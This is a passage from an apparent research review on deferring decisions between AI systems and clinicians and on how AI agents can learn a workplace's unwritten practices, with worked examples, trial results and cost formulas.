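The doctors made four errors in the 44 informative pairs, where coin tosses would have produced about 44. That is about 40 fewer errors among 2,000 patients, a benefit the p-value does not measure. Admitting only patients who scored above 7 would have prevented about 480 of the doctors' errors in a group that size, but it would also have sent home about a quarter of the patients who needed care. The doctors knew something useful, but they also admitted many people needlessly to avoid missing a dangerous bleed.

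The practitioners' knowledge was not necessarily tacit. They may have asked patients about blood-thinning drugs, which the score ignores but a form could easily record. They also saw exact laboratory results, which the score groups into bands, so two patients treated as identical could have had somewhat different haemoglobin levels. Alur and colleagues report similar results with other definitions of the features, but passing the test still shows only that the knowledge was missing from the model's inputs.

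Admission can also affect the outcome. A patient already on a ward may be more likely to have an urgent procedure, and the researchers would then count the admission as correct. They point out that a specialist, not the emergency doctor, usually decided on procedures, and that they counted readmissions among patients sent home. Both points reduce the problem but do not remove it.

### Practitioners who change the outcome

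The difficulty is greater when practitioners act to change the outcome. Schechtman, Brandon and colleagues (2025), in *Discretion in the Loop*, adapted the swap test to student advising at Georgia State University. Software there flagged students at risk, and five specially trained advisers held 5,269 meetings with the students assigned to them. In one example based on a real case, an adviser found a timetable with classrooms close together for a student whose medical condition made long walks impossible. The advisers logged which of 20 kinds of help they gave at each meeting. Five of these were significantly associated with students' later results, even among students with similar records. About one such test in 20 gives a significant result by chance, so some of the five may be flukes.

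Schechtman and colleagues also proved that records of features, actions and outcomes cannot establish on their own whether advisers chose well. Suppose students whom advisers send to talk to their instructor get lower marks than similar students. The advice may have done harm, or the advisers may have recognised students who were already in trouble and helped them a little. Both explanations can produce identical data. The advisers' notes mention money problems and personal circumstances, which suggests that they did use what students told them. To confirm that this made their help more effective, researchers would have to assign some of the help at random.

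Researchers can also ask whether the model provides any information that the practitioner does not already have. *When Clinical Judgment Becomes a Predictive Shortcut* (2026) points out that a model's predictions can improve simply because it passes on a judgement that the clinician has already made, as the first Epic sepsis model probably did. A stricter test measures how much the model's output adds to the clinician's own assessment and the other inputs combined.

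### From matched pairs to groups of patients

Matching works badly when there are many features. Even with nine features, 2,893 of the bleeding patients fell into 669 groups with identical records, most containing only a handful of people. A follow-up paper, *Integrating Expert Judgment and Algorithmic Decision Making* (Alur, Laine and colleagues, 2024), used an algorithm to sort patients into seven larger groups. It aimed for groups in which no simple decision tree (a short series of yes-or-no questions about the features) could usefully predict who would need care. Within these groups, the doctors' decisions still carried information about who would need it.

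Adding the doctors' decisions to the predictions lowered the average squared error only from 0.144 to 0.136, a difference that could be due to chance. The researchers therefore considered what would happen if a hospital used the doctors' judgement selectively. For each of the seven groups, it could admit everyone, discharge everyone or leave the decision to the doctor, which gives 3⁷ = 2,187 possible policies.

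One policy left a single group to the doctors and automated 86% of decisions. Sensitivity fell from the doctors' 99.7% to 97.4%, while the share of patients admitted among those who did not need care fell from 77.0% to 53.6%. If 42% of the 724 test patients needed care, as in the full sample, that means about 100 fewer needless admissions and seven more missed patients. Guidelines call for a sensitivity of at least 99%, so the researchers caution against using this policy. They also compared the policies on the same patients they used to report the results, so the best results are probably partly due to luck.

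### The rule for deferral

Deferral is a system's passing of a decision to a person instead of making it. In learning to defer, developers train the system to choose between the two, using past cases for which they have the features, the correct answer and a person's judgement. The aim is to minimise the average cost of all decisions:

Average cost = E[(1 − r(x)) × model's loss + r(x) × (person's loss + c)]

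For a case with features x, r(x) is 0 if the system keeps the case and 1 if it passes it on. The loss measures how bad an error is, and c is the cost of the person's time. If the choice made for one case has no effect on the others, the system can minimise the average by taking the cheaper option each time. Keeping the case costs the model's expected loss, and passing it on costs the person's expected loss plus c. The system should therefore:

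Defer when E[model's loss | x] > E[person's loss | x] + c

If every error counts as 1, the expected losses are error rates. When several people are available, *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (2026) gives each expert a separate fee, and the best choice is whoever has the lowest expected loss plus fee. A system that passes on whatever it is unsure about follows a different rule, because it doesn't account for the chance that the person is even more likely to get those cases wrong.

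The system has to estimate these error rates from data. *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (Mozannar and Sontag, 2020) provides a standard way to train it. The method treats "pass it on" as one more answer alongside the diagnoses, and rewards that answer on training cases where the expert was right. With enough data and a flexible enough model, it leads to the best rule.

### An example with three kinds of photograph

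Suppose an eye clinic takes 1,000 photographs. Because a specialist's time is valuable, the clinic wants to send a photograph to one only if this lowers the chance of an error by more than 3 percentage points, so c is 0.03.

| Photographs | Number | Model's error rate | Specialist's error rate | Specialist's error rate plus c | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 600 | 2% | 4% | 7% | Keep |
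| Slightly blurred | 300 | 10% | 8% | 11% | Keep |
| Taken after eye surgery | 100 | 30% | 10% | 13% | Pass on |

The clinic could also use the model alone, the specialist alone, or a split that passes on the blurred photographs too.

| Who decides | Errors | Photographs passed on | Errors plus cost of time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 72 | 0 | 72 |
| Specialist alone | 58 | 1,000 | 88 |
| Specialist reads blurred and post-surgery photographs | 46 | 400 | 58 |
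| Specialist reads post-surgery photographs only | 52 | 100 | 55 |

The last option makes fewer errors than either the model or the specialist alone, and takes a tenth of the specialist's time. Sending the blurred photographs to the specialist as well would prevent six more errors, but it would add 300 readings, which the clinic considers as bad as nine errors.

The calculation goes wrong if the specialist's error rate comes from different cases. Suppose the clinic knows only the specialist's overall error rate, 5.8%, and applies it to every kind of photograph. It then calculates a figure of 8.8% for passing on a blurred photograph, which is lower than the model's 10%, so it passes on all 400 of the harder photographs. It expects 35 errors in total and gets 46, because the overall rate included many easy photographs.

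The harm is greater if the specialist had more information when the clinic measured the error rate than when the system is running. Suppose the 10% error rate for post-surgery photographs comes from a hospital where the specialist could examine the patient and look at earlier images. With only one photograph on a screen, the same specialist might get 35% wrong. If the clinic still passes these photographs to the specialist and leaves the rest to the model, it will make 77 errors, five more than the model alone. A clinic should therefore measure its practitioners on the same kinds of case they will see when the system is running, with the same information and time.

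### From replayed decisions to trials with patients

Google DeepMind (2023) and Google Research developed an early medical system of this kind, CoDoC (Complementarity-Driven Deferral to Clinical Workflow). It learned from past cases at which confidence scores clinicians had been more accurate than the AI tool. On a large set of British mammograms, it produced 25% fewer false positives than the usual reading by two radiologists, with the same rate of missed cancers and 66% less work for clinicians. In tuberculosis screening, it helped with three of five commercial AI tools. With the other two, no deferral rule based on the confidence score could have made a significant difference. Google DeepMind described the settings as hypothetical because the researchers tested the system on past decisions, and no radiologists worked with it.

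*Learning to Defer with Guidance on Real World Medical Data* (Sun, Strong and Noble, 2026) also used recorded readings. Its main dataset, Collab-CXR, contains 324 chest X-rays that radiologists read both with and without help from AI. Across 14 possible findings, accuracy was 91.9% for the radiologists alone, 92.0% for the AI and 92.3% for radiologists with AI help. A system that chose between the AI and an unaided radiologist reached 92.0%, no better than the AI alone. When Sun and colleagues added the option of a radiologist with AI help, accuracy rose to 97.5%, with 38% of decisions going to people.

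This gain is surprisingly large. The best system did equally well when it was given only the name of the finding and not the image, so it could only pick one kind of reader for each of the 14 findings. In simulations that Sun and colleagues designed to resemble these data, radiologists with AI help were usually less accurate than the better of the AI and the unaided radiologist for that finding. Adding radiologists with AI help as an option should therefore have made little difference to such a system. Other researchers need to repeat the result before a hospital relies on it.

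An experiment with professional radiologists by Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) points the other way. Showing radiologists the AI's predictions did not improve their performance on average, but giving them patient information that the AI lacked did. This is more direct evidence than the swap test, because the experimenters controlled what the radiologists could see. The useful information was already in a form they could hand over, so it was not tacit.

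The radiologists gave the AI's predictions too little weight. They also treated those predictions as independent of their own information, although both may come from the same shadow. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that, unless radiologists can correct these mistakes, the best design assigns most cases to either a radiologist or the AI alone, rather than to a radiologist with AI help.

Breast screening trials have tested simpler routing on patients. In Spain, Elías-Cabot, Romero-Martín and colleagues (2026) compared two ways of reading mammograms from the same 31,301 women. In the standard way, two radiologists read every mammogram. In the other, software classed low-risk mammograms as normal without any radiologist, and two radiologists read the rest with AI support. The second way cut radiologists' workload by 63.6% and, according to AuntMinnie's *Mammography AI approach finds more breast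 cancers, reduces workload*, found more cancers. The extra cancers must have come from the mammograms that radiologists read, since the software had classed the others as normal, so they are evidence for the AI support and not for leaving low-risk cases to the software.

A Swedish randomised trial of 105,934 women kept a person in every decision. In the AI group, software scored each mammogram from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those scoring 1 to 9 and two read those scoring 10, according to AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*. Over two years, doctors diagnosed 1.55 cancers per 1,000 women between screenings in the AI group and 1.76 in the control group, according to ICT&Health's *AI-supported mammography leads to fewer aggressive breast cancers*. With about 53,000 women in each group, these rates amount to roughly 82 and 93 cancers, a difference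 that could easily be due to chance.

Both trials suggest that routing can save much reading time without an obvious loss of accuracy. But the software sorted mammograms by cancer risk and did not estimate where a radiologist would do better than the AI. No trial has yet had practitioners treat patients under the deferral rule itself.

### Few recorded judgements and changing practitioners

Hospitals usually record only the final decision, not what each practitioner would have decided alone. The eye clinic would need about 138 post-surgery photographs with confirmed diagnoses to estimate the specialist's 10% error rate on them to within 5 percentage points, with 95% confidence. Only one photograph in ten is taken after surgery, so the specialist would have to read nearly 1,400 photographs to get that many. In Collab-CXR, different combinations of radiologists had read different images, so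 Sun and colleagues had to treat up to ten radiologists as one average reader.

Averaging specialists' error rates can hide differences that matter. Suppose that two specialists get 3% and 13% of blurred photographs wrong. Their average is 8%, so the clinic in the example would keep these photographs. It would do better to pass them to the more accurate specialist, whose errors and time together count as 6%, and keep them only when the other is on duty. *Learning To Defer To A Population With Limited Demonstrations* (2025) addresses cases where only a few judgements from each expert are on record.

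A practitioner's accuracy also changes during the day. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) cites a study of 197 radiologists whose specificity on mammograms was 83% in the early morning and 72% in the late morning. The paper's system estimates a person's current reliability from their recent record of right and wrong answers. It did better than ordinary learning to defer in tests with simulated experts. In a clinic, the correct answer may arrive weeks later, when it is little help in judging how tired someone is today. The paper also tests delayed and missing feedback, again in simulation.

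The deferral system can itself cause the fatigue by passing on too many cases. In *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation*, Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues (2026) mention a radiologist who made a critical misdiagnosis after reading 162 cases in a day, when 50 is typical. If each case makes an error on the next more likely, the system can no longer decide each case in isolation, because passing one on now raises the risk of error on later ones. Zhang and colleagues, who likewise simulated the fatigue, use a system that counts the cases it has already passed on and keeps the total within set limits.

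Removing the easy cases may affect practitioners in ways that these simulations leave out. A radiologist who sees only difficult images may tire faster, lose a sense of what normal looks like, or start to assume that anything the system passes on must be abnormal. The clinic also stops learning how well its practitioners would do on the cases the model keeps. The clinic can limit both problems by giving practitioners a small random sample of those cases, mixed in with the rest and not identified.

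### Knowledge that the system cannot use for routing

A deferral system can act only on the features it has. Suppose it cannot distinguish between 1,000 photographs, of which the model gets 50 wrong and the specialist 60. Under the rule, the system keeps them all. Yet the specialist might have caught 40 of the model's 50 errors, perhaps by remembering a patient or noticing something the data doesn't include. The system cannot pass on only those 40 because its data doesn't distinguish them from the rest. Passing on all 1,000 would prevent the 40 errors but introduce 50 new ones.

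More training data of the same kind would not help. Practitioners therefore need a way to claim a case that the system would otherwise keep, and the clinic has to check the results of these claims as carefully as those of any other override. The clinic can also run the swap test on the random sample of kept cases. If specialists distinguish between cases that the model does not, the clinic can ask them what they noticed. A fact such as the use of blood thinners can become a new field, which the system can then use to decide which cases to pass on. If the specialists cannot say, the system will go on keeping such cases unless a practitioner claims them.

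## Teaching an AI agent how a workplace does things

Unlike a deferral system, which can use only the features its developers gave it, an AI agent can look for more information. An agent is a system built on a language model that takes a series of actions with tools. It can read a clinic's old letters and rosters, follow the shared inbox, ask the receptionist questions and keep notes for next time. In principle, it could learn local practices that no training data contains.

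The agent also acts on what it has learned. If a risk score is based on a misunderstanding of the job, someone sees the wrong score and may ignore it. An agent with the same misunderstanding may book forty patients for half past eight, before the first bus arrives, and every booking will look correct in the calendar.

There are four main ways for an agent to learn local practice, and a project can combine them.

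| Way of learning | What it takes from staff | Sign that it is failing |
|---|---|---|
| Written rules and skill files | Time to write them and keep them current | The agent gets worse at tasks it could already do, or never opens the file |
| Interviews with experts | An hour or two from each expert, plus checking | The stated rules do not reproduce the expert's own past decisions |
| Inference from past decisions | Little time, but access to the records | Several different rules fit the records equally well |
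| Apprenticeship with corrections | Weeks or months of reviewing the agent's work | Corrections become rare while errors continue |

Most of the evidence comes from programming and other office work. None of the experiments below tested an agent that had to learn local practice in a clinic or a social service.

### Written rules and skill files

A skill file is a folder of plain-language instructions for one type of task, sometimes with scripts, templates or worked examples. The agent opens it when a task seems to call for it. *SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) measured how much such files help on 87 tasks in eight fields, with the results checked automatically. The study tested 18 combinations of a language model and the software that connects it to files and tools. Each combination attempted every task three times with skill files written by people and three times without skill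 files.

The files raised the average success rate from 33.9% to 50.5%. Every combination improved, by 4 to 26 percentage points. The average probably overstates the effect of a typical file, because the project rejected tasks on which the files made no measurable difference. Gains were smallest in mathematics (10 points) and software engineering (12 points), which models' training data already covers well, and largest in natural science (29 points). A ward's own habits are even less likely to be in that data, so a good file about them might help a lot. But the files in the experiment covered general expertise, such as how to process a scientific signal, not the habits of one office.

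In the three combinations where Li and colleagues had agents write the files themselves, success fell 8 to 12 points below the rate with no files. Sometimes the agent never found the file it had written, and sometimes writing it took effort away from the task. In other cases the file sounded confident but was wrong. A hospital should worry most about these errors, since a busy manager may well approve a fluent manual without checking it.

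Files written by people can also make an agent perform worse. *SoK* (2026), a survey of research on agent skills, reports that the files lowered scores on 16 of 84 tasks in an earlier version of the same benchmark, one of them by 39 points. It suggests that this happened where the model could already do the task and the file gave conflicting advice. Li and colleagues found that sets of files with no more than three modules worked better than exhaustive ones.

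Programmers often write a similar file to tell a coding agent about a particular codebase. *Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, 2026) found that these files did not generally raise success rates and added more than 20% to the cost. Agents followed the instructions, so the files were useful for specifying unusual practices, but general overviews of the codebase did not help. A clinic's file likewise doesn't need to explain what a clinic is, but it is worth stating that patients from the island can come only on Tuesdays, when the ferry runs.

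*Knowledge Activation* (Bakal, 2026) reports a survey of 67 engineers at Yahoo who use a collection of 87 skill files. They estimated that the files save them an average of 2.6 hours a week. Bakal works for Yahoo and designed the framework behind the files. Without the files, according to Bakal, the agent guesses at one company convention after another, engineers correct it, and senior staff spend their time supplying what it could not infer. Writing the files also takes senior staff time, but they have to explain a convention again only when it changes.

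### Interviews with experts

Interviews are the oldest method. The expert systems of the 1980s showed their main weakness: experts asked for rules will supply them whether or not they follow those rules themselves. Interviews can still work well when the knowledge is easy to state. *How to Build AI Agents by Augmenting LLMs* (Ulan uulu, Kulyabin and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent built at Siemens that draws charts of engineering simulations. The researchers interviewed two experts, one in the simulation software and one in chart design, for 60 to 90 minutes each. They asked the experts to describe their usual process and talk through example tasks, and recorded the sessions with their consent.

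The team turned firm rules into program code, such as checking that an optimisation has converged before analysing anything else. They put looser advice, such as using dashed lines for results that have not converged, into the language model's instructions. In tests on five scenarios, the agent's output averaged 2.60 on a scale from 0 to 3, compared with 0.85 for a version that could search documents but lacked the experts' rules.

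That is a large gain from about three hours of interviews. However, the experts stated their rules so clearly that the team didn't need to interpret them. Ulan uulu and colleagues call the design advice tacit, but the expert put it into words as soon as someone asked. In Collins's terms it was relational knowledge, which people can write down if they make the effort. The result is a good reason to write such knowledge down, but it is little evidence about what experts cannot state.

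Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AI Expert Twin*, aim to build a tutor from a master jade carver's expertise. They have interviewed the carver and recorded his work, from the first design to the teaching of apprentices. They plan to sort this material into what he does, what he pays attention to and how he decides. The tutor might tell a learner to slow down when the stone's resistance changes, because the stone may be about to fracture. A video can show the carver slowing down, but not the resistance he feels in his hands that made him do so. The researchers have not yet finished the model or tested a tutor with learners.

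An agent could also conduct the interviews. Zuin, Mastelini and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging Large Language Models for Tacit Knowledge Discovery in Organizational Contexts*, simulated this in 864 runs with invented companies of 20 to 200 employees. The agent had to describe a table of company data. Facts about each column had spread from one fully informed employee to others, the way a disease does. The agent started near the bottom of the hierarchy, asked questions, updated its description and scored it for gaps. It then decided whether to stay with the same employee or move to another, giving priority to anyone a colleague had mentioned.

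Zuin and colleagues report "full-knowledge recall" in 820 runs, or 94.9%. The term means only that the final description mentioned every column, and the agent had the column names from the start. Results on content were weaker. On a scale from 1 to 5, a language model rated the descriptions 4.4 for faithfulness to the original but only 2.7 for coherence.

The employees in the simulation were also language models, and each had its share of the facts in writing. The simulation therefore left out the problem Polanyi described, that people know things they cannot put into words. It tested whether an agent can find the right people to ask, which is difficult in a large hospital. Even that would take up staff time, because in the companies with 200 employees the agent made about 36 contacts on average to describe one table. Kunumi, the company behind the project, has begun a trial with its own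 staff and says that early results are encouraging, but gives no figures.

### Inference from past decisions

A developer can give a language model a set of experts' decisions and have it describe the pattern, instead of asking the experts how they decide. Cho, Funk and colleagues (2026) tried this with maths tutoring in *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves*. They used chats between tutors and primary school pupils that each ended in a pupil's mistake, paired with a novice tutor's reply and the reply an expert teacher would have given. They showed 320 of these chats to GPT-4o and asked it to set out the experts' thinking as a series of steps.

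They then recruited 500 people with no experience of tutoring maths and randomly divided them into five groups. They analysed data from 456, excluding those who ignored the instructions or failed an attention check. One group received the steps drawn from the chats. Another received a three-step guide that earlier researchers had developed from interviews with four expert tutors. Two groups received other guides written by the model, and the last received only examples. Each person then replied to five pupils' mistakes, and GPT-4o scored the replies from 0 to 10 for usefulness and caring.

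| Guidance for novices | Average shortfall from experts' score |
|---|---|
| Examples only | 0.84 |
| Guide from interviews with experts | 0.43 |
| Model's guide, written without seeing the chats | 0.48 |
| Model's guide from the chats, limited to three steps | 0.46 |
| Model's guide from the chats, with any number of steps | −0.09 |

The last group did about as well as the experts, and its shortfall was 0.52 points smaller than that of the group with the interview-based guide. This supports Polanyi's claim that experts know more than they can tell, but the details weaken that support. The advantage over the interview-based guide was clear only for caring, and the difference in usefulness could have been due to chance. The best guide told tutors to begin by acknowledging the pupil's effort, which a tutor can learn to do in a minute, and about 60% of replies in that group opened with a phrase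 such as "Good try".

In a related test, GPT-4o wrote the replies. Overall, the replies it wrote using general tips from two university teaching websites scored statistically the same as those it wrote using the guide drawn from the chats. The guide produced more useful replies than the tips, so the model had found something specific to maths. When experienced tutors scored a sample of replies, their ratings agreed fairly well with the model's for caring but only moderately for usefulness. The test did not measure whether pupils learned anything.

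This method takes experts very little time if the decisions are already on record, but it needs enough of them. Guides based on one to three chats gave unstable results. An older, weaker model could not produce a helpful guide even from the full set of chats.

### Two rules that fit the same records

Even a large record of past decisions may not reveal the rule behind them. In an invented example, an agent at an eye clinic has to learn how a nurse chooses appointment times.

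| Patient | Age | Journey to the clinic | Time the nurse chose |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 78 | 90 minutes | After 10 |
| 2 | 34 | 15 minutes | Before 10 |
| 3 | 71 | 2 hours | After 10 |
| 4 | 52 | 20 minutes | Before 10 |
| 5 | 83 | 75 minutes | After 10 |
| 6 | 45 | 10 minutes | Before 10 |

Giving later appointments to patients aged 70 or over would reproduce all six decisions, and so would giving them to patients who travel for more than an hour. A test against these records would therefore give both rules a perfect score. The next patient is 41 and lives two hours away. The age rule gives her an appointment at half past eight, and the travel rule gives her one after ten. The nurse was thinking of the first bus, which arrives at a quarter to ten, so an agent that had learned the age rule would make the patient miss her appointment.

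More records help only if they include patients on whom the rules disagree. Suppose these make up 5% of the clinic's patients. The chance that n records contain none of them is:

Chance of no telling case = 0.95ⁿ

For 20 records this is 36%, and for 60 it is still 5%. A single telling case may also mislead, because the nurse might have been doing that patient a favour. If her real reason was that some patients need a relative to drive them, no number of records will reveal it, because the form has no field for this.

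The agent could instead look for a case on which its candidate rules disagree and ask the nurse about it. "When would you book a 41-year-old who lives two hours away?" is easier for her to answer reliably than "What is your rule?", because she makes that kind of decision every day. The agent should then ask why. If she mentions the bus, the agent will know to change the appointment times when the bus timetable changes, which it could not have learned from either rule. Her explanation might be wrong, like those of the participants in Polanyi's shock experiment, so the agent should keep comparing it with what she does.

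### Practising on finished work

An agent can ask about a gap in its knowledge only if it has some sign that the gap exists. *PRAXIS* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a coding agent that had no such sign. Its task was to write a function that sets up a system for searching documents and answering questions about them. The code ran without error but failed every test, because the agent had broken two conventions that the project's developers had never written down.

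The first concerned the search, where the project wrapped each user's question in a standard template before converting it to numbers for comparison with the documents. The documents needed the same template to match properly, but the agent did not apply it. The second was that the new function had to register its language model in a shared directory, where later stages of the program would look for it. Without the entry, those stages silently switched to a default model. The agent's recorded reasoning showed no sign that it had suspected either problem, although it had access to all the relevant code.

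PRAXIS is a method for finding such conventions before the agent starts real work:

1. The system removes the body of an existing function, and the agent tries to write it again from a description.
2. The system runs the old and new versions on the same inputs and shows the agent where the results differ.
3. The agent revises its version up to three times. If differences remain, it sees the original.
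4. The agent writes notes on what it had missed, each with the situation where it applies, the evidence for it and a confidence score.
5. The system attaches each note to the function it concerns and to related functions that the note may affect.

When the agent later opens one of these functions, any note with a high enough confidence score appears with the code. The agent does not have to search for the note, which matters because it would have no indication that anything was missing.

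Jiang and colleagues tested PRAXIS on a benchmark of 131 specialised programming tasks, using the model DeepSeek-V3.2. The agent solved 25 tasks (19.1%) at the first attempt without PRAXIS and 42 (32.1%) with it. The best competing agent solved 36, only six fewer than PRAXIS. PRAXIS's success rate fell to 27.5% when the agent took its notes from reading the code instead of practising, and to 28.2% when the system retrieved the notes by text search instead of showing them automatically. The benefit varied greatly between models. Success rose from 16% to 43% with GPT-5.5, but only from 26% to 27% with Qwen3.6-Plus.

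The practice uses extra computing time, but only once for each codebase. Wrong or misplaced notes would be a sign of failure. Two engineers checked 75 notes and rated them an average of 4.3 out of 5 for truthfulness, so most, but not all, were sound.

Jiang and colleagues' own results suggest that this knowledge also exists outside developers' minds, although they say it does not. PRAXIS recovered it without asking any developers. Nobody had stated the conventions, but the existing code followed them, so an agent could find them by comparing its own attempts with that code. The method cannot recover knowledge that has left no trace in the work.

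### Apprenticeship with corrections

In an apprenticeship, the agent works alongside a practitioner and learns from corrections. In *Nurture-First Agent Development*, Zhang (2026) proposes that a practitioner start with a nearly empty agent and teach it through daily conversation. The agent logs decisions, explanations and mistakes. Every few weeks, software searches the log for patterns, the practitioner confirms or rejects them, and the confirmed ones go into skill files. The agent loads a few basic principles at the start of every session, opens skill files when it needs them, and searches the raw log for similar past cases.

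The design has had one trial so far, with a share analyst who had about 400 old research notes to start from. In the second week, the agent recommended buying a semiconductor company because its sales were growing fast. The analyst replied that heavy spending on factories would hold down the company's spare cash for years, and that cash should count for much more in such industries. The agent recorded the mistake and added a rule to its evaluation method. The analyst judged 38% of the agent's analyses useful in the first three weeks, and 74% after about three months.

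The trial had no comparison group and did not check whether the recommendations made money, so Zhang rightly presents it as an illustration. The agent may have learned only to agree with the analyst. The semiconductor correction also shows another form of the problem of the two rules. The analyst, as quoted, said only that cash should count "much more heavily", but the agent's new rule multiplied the weight of cash by 1.5. Many other numbers would have fitted the correction equally well.

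Zhang argues that the agent's knowledge cannot lose value from one round of consolidation to the next if only well-supported patterns are kept. The main risk is that the person who confirms the patterns is mistaken, and Zhang assumes this does not happen.

Weber and Taneja (2026), in *The Digital Apprentice*, propose a similar design for a professional's assistant. At first the agent only observes. It then drafts work for review and gains permission to act one skill at a time. The system stores each rejected version with its correction and uses these pairs to steer later drafts. Once there are enough pairs, developers can retrain the model on them.

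The pilot tested little of this. It used 40 to 60 prompts per condition and a public collection of professional material. With plain document search, the drafts averaged 0.72 out of 1 for qualities such as fit with the expert's method and style. After the system had turned the collection into guides to method and style, they averaged 0.96. Another language model scored the drafts before any person had reviewed them. Guides to an expert's method and style could be expected to raise scores for matching them, so the result does not show that the advice was better. Weber and Taneja say the pilot illustrates the mechanism but does not establish a general result.

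The most useful part of their paper may be its warning that when a reviewer makes fewer and fewer corrections, the agent may have learned the job or the reviewer may have stopped reading carefully. They recommend planting occasional errors to see whether the reviewer catches them. A clinic could do this with drafts that never reach a patient, though the checks would take some of the time the agent is supposed to save.

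### What may resist being written down

All four methods can end in written notes, so it would help to know how much of a judgement such notes can hold. Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, estimated this for 42 prediction tasks in seven fields, from software and law to fiction and jokes. They used 2.8 million texts and records of what people had done with them, such as accepting a paper, giving a story a prize or voting for an answer. For each task they trained three kinds of model to predict those choices:

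- The first used only checks that a computer program can carry out, such as whether new code passes its tests.
- The second added criteria that people can put into words, such as whether every step of a proof is justified, which a language model then applied to each text.
- The third learned directly from the texts and the choices, as well as using the written criteria.

If the third model predicts better than the second, it has picked up something that the written criteria left out. The share of predictable preference that the criteria capture is:

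Articulable share = (AUROC of second model − 0.5) ÷ (AUROC of third model − 0.5)

For example, if the second model reaches 0.65 and the third 0.75, the share is 0.15 ÷ 0.25, or 60%. In software, mathematics, journalism and law, the share was generally 85% or more, though some tasks fell well below that. In humour, fiction and academic peer review, it was between 61% and 85%. The share tended to be lower when more people took part in a judgement. Spangher and colleagues see this as consistent with Collins's idea that some tacit knowledge belongs to a community.

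They searched hard for criteria they might have missed, and estimated that finding more would not close the gaps. They claim only that the other explanations they tested do not account for a gap, not that the gap is tacit knowledge. They advise relying on written instructions where the gap is small, and considering leaving the judgement to people where the gap is large and training does not close it.

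"Tacit" in the paper's title means that this part of the preference was hard to write down, not that a model couldn't learn it, since the third model did. The measurement does not cover anything that even the third model could not learn. That model also had thousands of recorded choices for most tasks, whereas a ward may have a few dozen. An agent in a small workplace may therefore be unable to learn a judgement that nobody can write down, even if a model could learn it from enough examples.

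The data included no clinical or social service decisions. The closest evidence Spangher and colleagues mention is earlier research on food-safety inspectors, who disagreed 60% of the time when they applied the same written code to identical conditions. More rules did not reduce the disagreement, but having inspectors review each other's work did. Caseworkers in a child protection office may disagree in the same way, in which case an agent that learned from one caseworker would learn only one of several local practices.

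### From code to clinics

The coding results depend on conditions that are rare in clinics and social services. A program either passes its tests or fails them, usually within minutes, and the agent can try again without hurting anyone. In a clinic, the result of a decision may take months to appear, and nobody sees what would have happened under the other choice. PRAXIS could treat the existing function as the right answer because the project's software relied on it. A hospital could hide a past referral decision, have an agent make it again and compare the two, but a difference would show only that the agent disagreed with whoever made the original decision, who may have been wrong.

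Clinical records are also less complete than software records. Everything that determines how a program behaves is in its code or the systems it uses, so a convention leaves traces there, whereas an agreement between the day and night shifts may leave no trace in the records. The gains of 13 points for PRAXIS and 17 for skill files are therefore not estimates of the gains a clinic should expect.

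Some of the failures are more likely to carry over than the gains. An agent that missed a convention despite having all the relevant code will probably miss one that is not in the records. This is a reason to show local notes when the agent needs them, for example by displaying the note about the bus whenever it opens the booking screen. The finding that agents write poor manuals for themselves probably carries over too, since a clinic would have no automatic test to expose a bad one. The tutoring study is closer to clinical and social work than the coding studies because it concerned what to say to a person, but it measured the wording of replies and not what happened to the pupils.

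### Bad habits and other people's secrets

An agent that learns from what staff do will also learn their shortcuts and prejudices. For example, an agent that learned from the decisions Allegheny County made before it had the risk score could repeat the racial gap in those decisions, even if no one had written it as a rule. Zhang acknowledges that an agent may absorb its user's biases along with their expertise, and Yuan and colleagues warn against treating one expert's way as the only valid one. Watson for Oncology similarly reproduced the preferences of doctors at one hospital.

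Writing down a habit also makes it easier to question, provided that someone compares it with results and with what other practitioners do. In Zhang's trial, the agent flagged possible errors of judgement four times, and the analyst said that two of these warnings had improved a decision. The clinic's agent, for example, should not learn to give late appointments to everyone over 70 if the only reason was that a doctor who has since retired preferred it.

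Observation also raises the question of consent. The Siemens experts agreed to have their interviews about charts recorded. In a clinic or on a child protection hotline, the recording would include patients, callers and children. Weber and Taneja say that before observation begins, an organisation must establish a legal basis for it and the rights of the people observed. A nurse's consent does not cover the patient she is talking to, and it may not be freely given if her employer is the one asking.

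Recording may also change the work. People who know that an agent is learning from them may keep to the manual and hide the workarounds it most needs to learn, just as Allegheny County staff followed high scores for fear of being accused of ignoring the tool. Promising not to use the recordings to assess staff would help, if staff have reason to believe it.

### Skills and ownership

Staff may lose skills if an agent takes over the work through which they learned them. This is an inference, since none of these studies measured it. A junior receptionist who never arranges a difficult appointment may not learn which patients depend on the bus. When the senior receptionist leaves, the agent's notes will be the only record of local practice, and nobody will be able to tell when they are out of date. The agent would also learn less, because it would have fewer human decisions to learn from.

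The tutoring study suggests that captured knowledge can also teach people, since novices wrote better replies with the guide in front of them. But they wrote only five replies each, right after reading it, so the study doesn't show whether they would remember any of it. A workplace could have juniors decide some cases themselves before they see the agent's decisions. This would keep them in practice and produce fresh decisions to compare with the agent's.

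It is also unclear who should benefit from the stored corrections. Weber and Taneja describe them as belonging to the organisation, although they record one professional's judgement. Zhang leaves open who owns such knowledge. An expert who spends months correcting an agent may make it easier for her employer to manage without her, and an outside vendor might sell what she taught the agent to other hospitals. These risks give her good reason to teach it badly or not at all.

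An agent that depends on notes and corrections could also fail the way the Southeast Asian hospital's chatbot did, because staff gain nothing from keeping it up to date. The hospital should give staff paid time to teach the agent, and agree with them in writing on who may use the notes and what happens to the notes when the expert leaves or the vendor's contract ends.

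## Deciding when an agent should act, ask or hand over

However an agent learns local practice, it will meet cases that its notes don't cover. At each step it can act on what it knows, ask someone, wait for information already on its way, or hand the decision to someone else. Suppose the eye clinic's agent has to book a patient who lives two hours away, and nobody has told it about the first bus. It could book half past eight, ask the receptionist which time would suit, wait for the patient to answer a text about her journey, or hand the booking to the receptionist.

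### When a question is worth the interruption

Asking pays when the expected loss it avoids is greater than the cost of interrupting someone:

Ask when (p − e) × L > c

Here p is the chance that the agent's own choice is wrong, e is the chance that its choice is still wrong after asking, L is the loss from a wrong choice, and c is the loss from the interruption.

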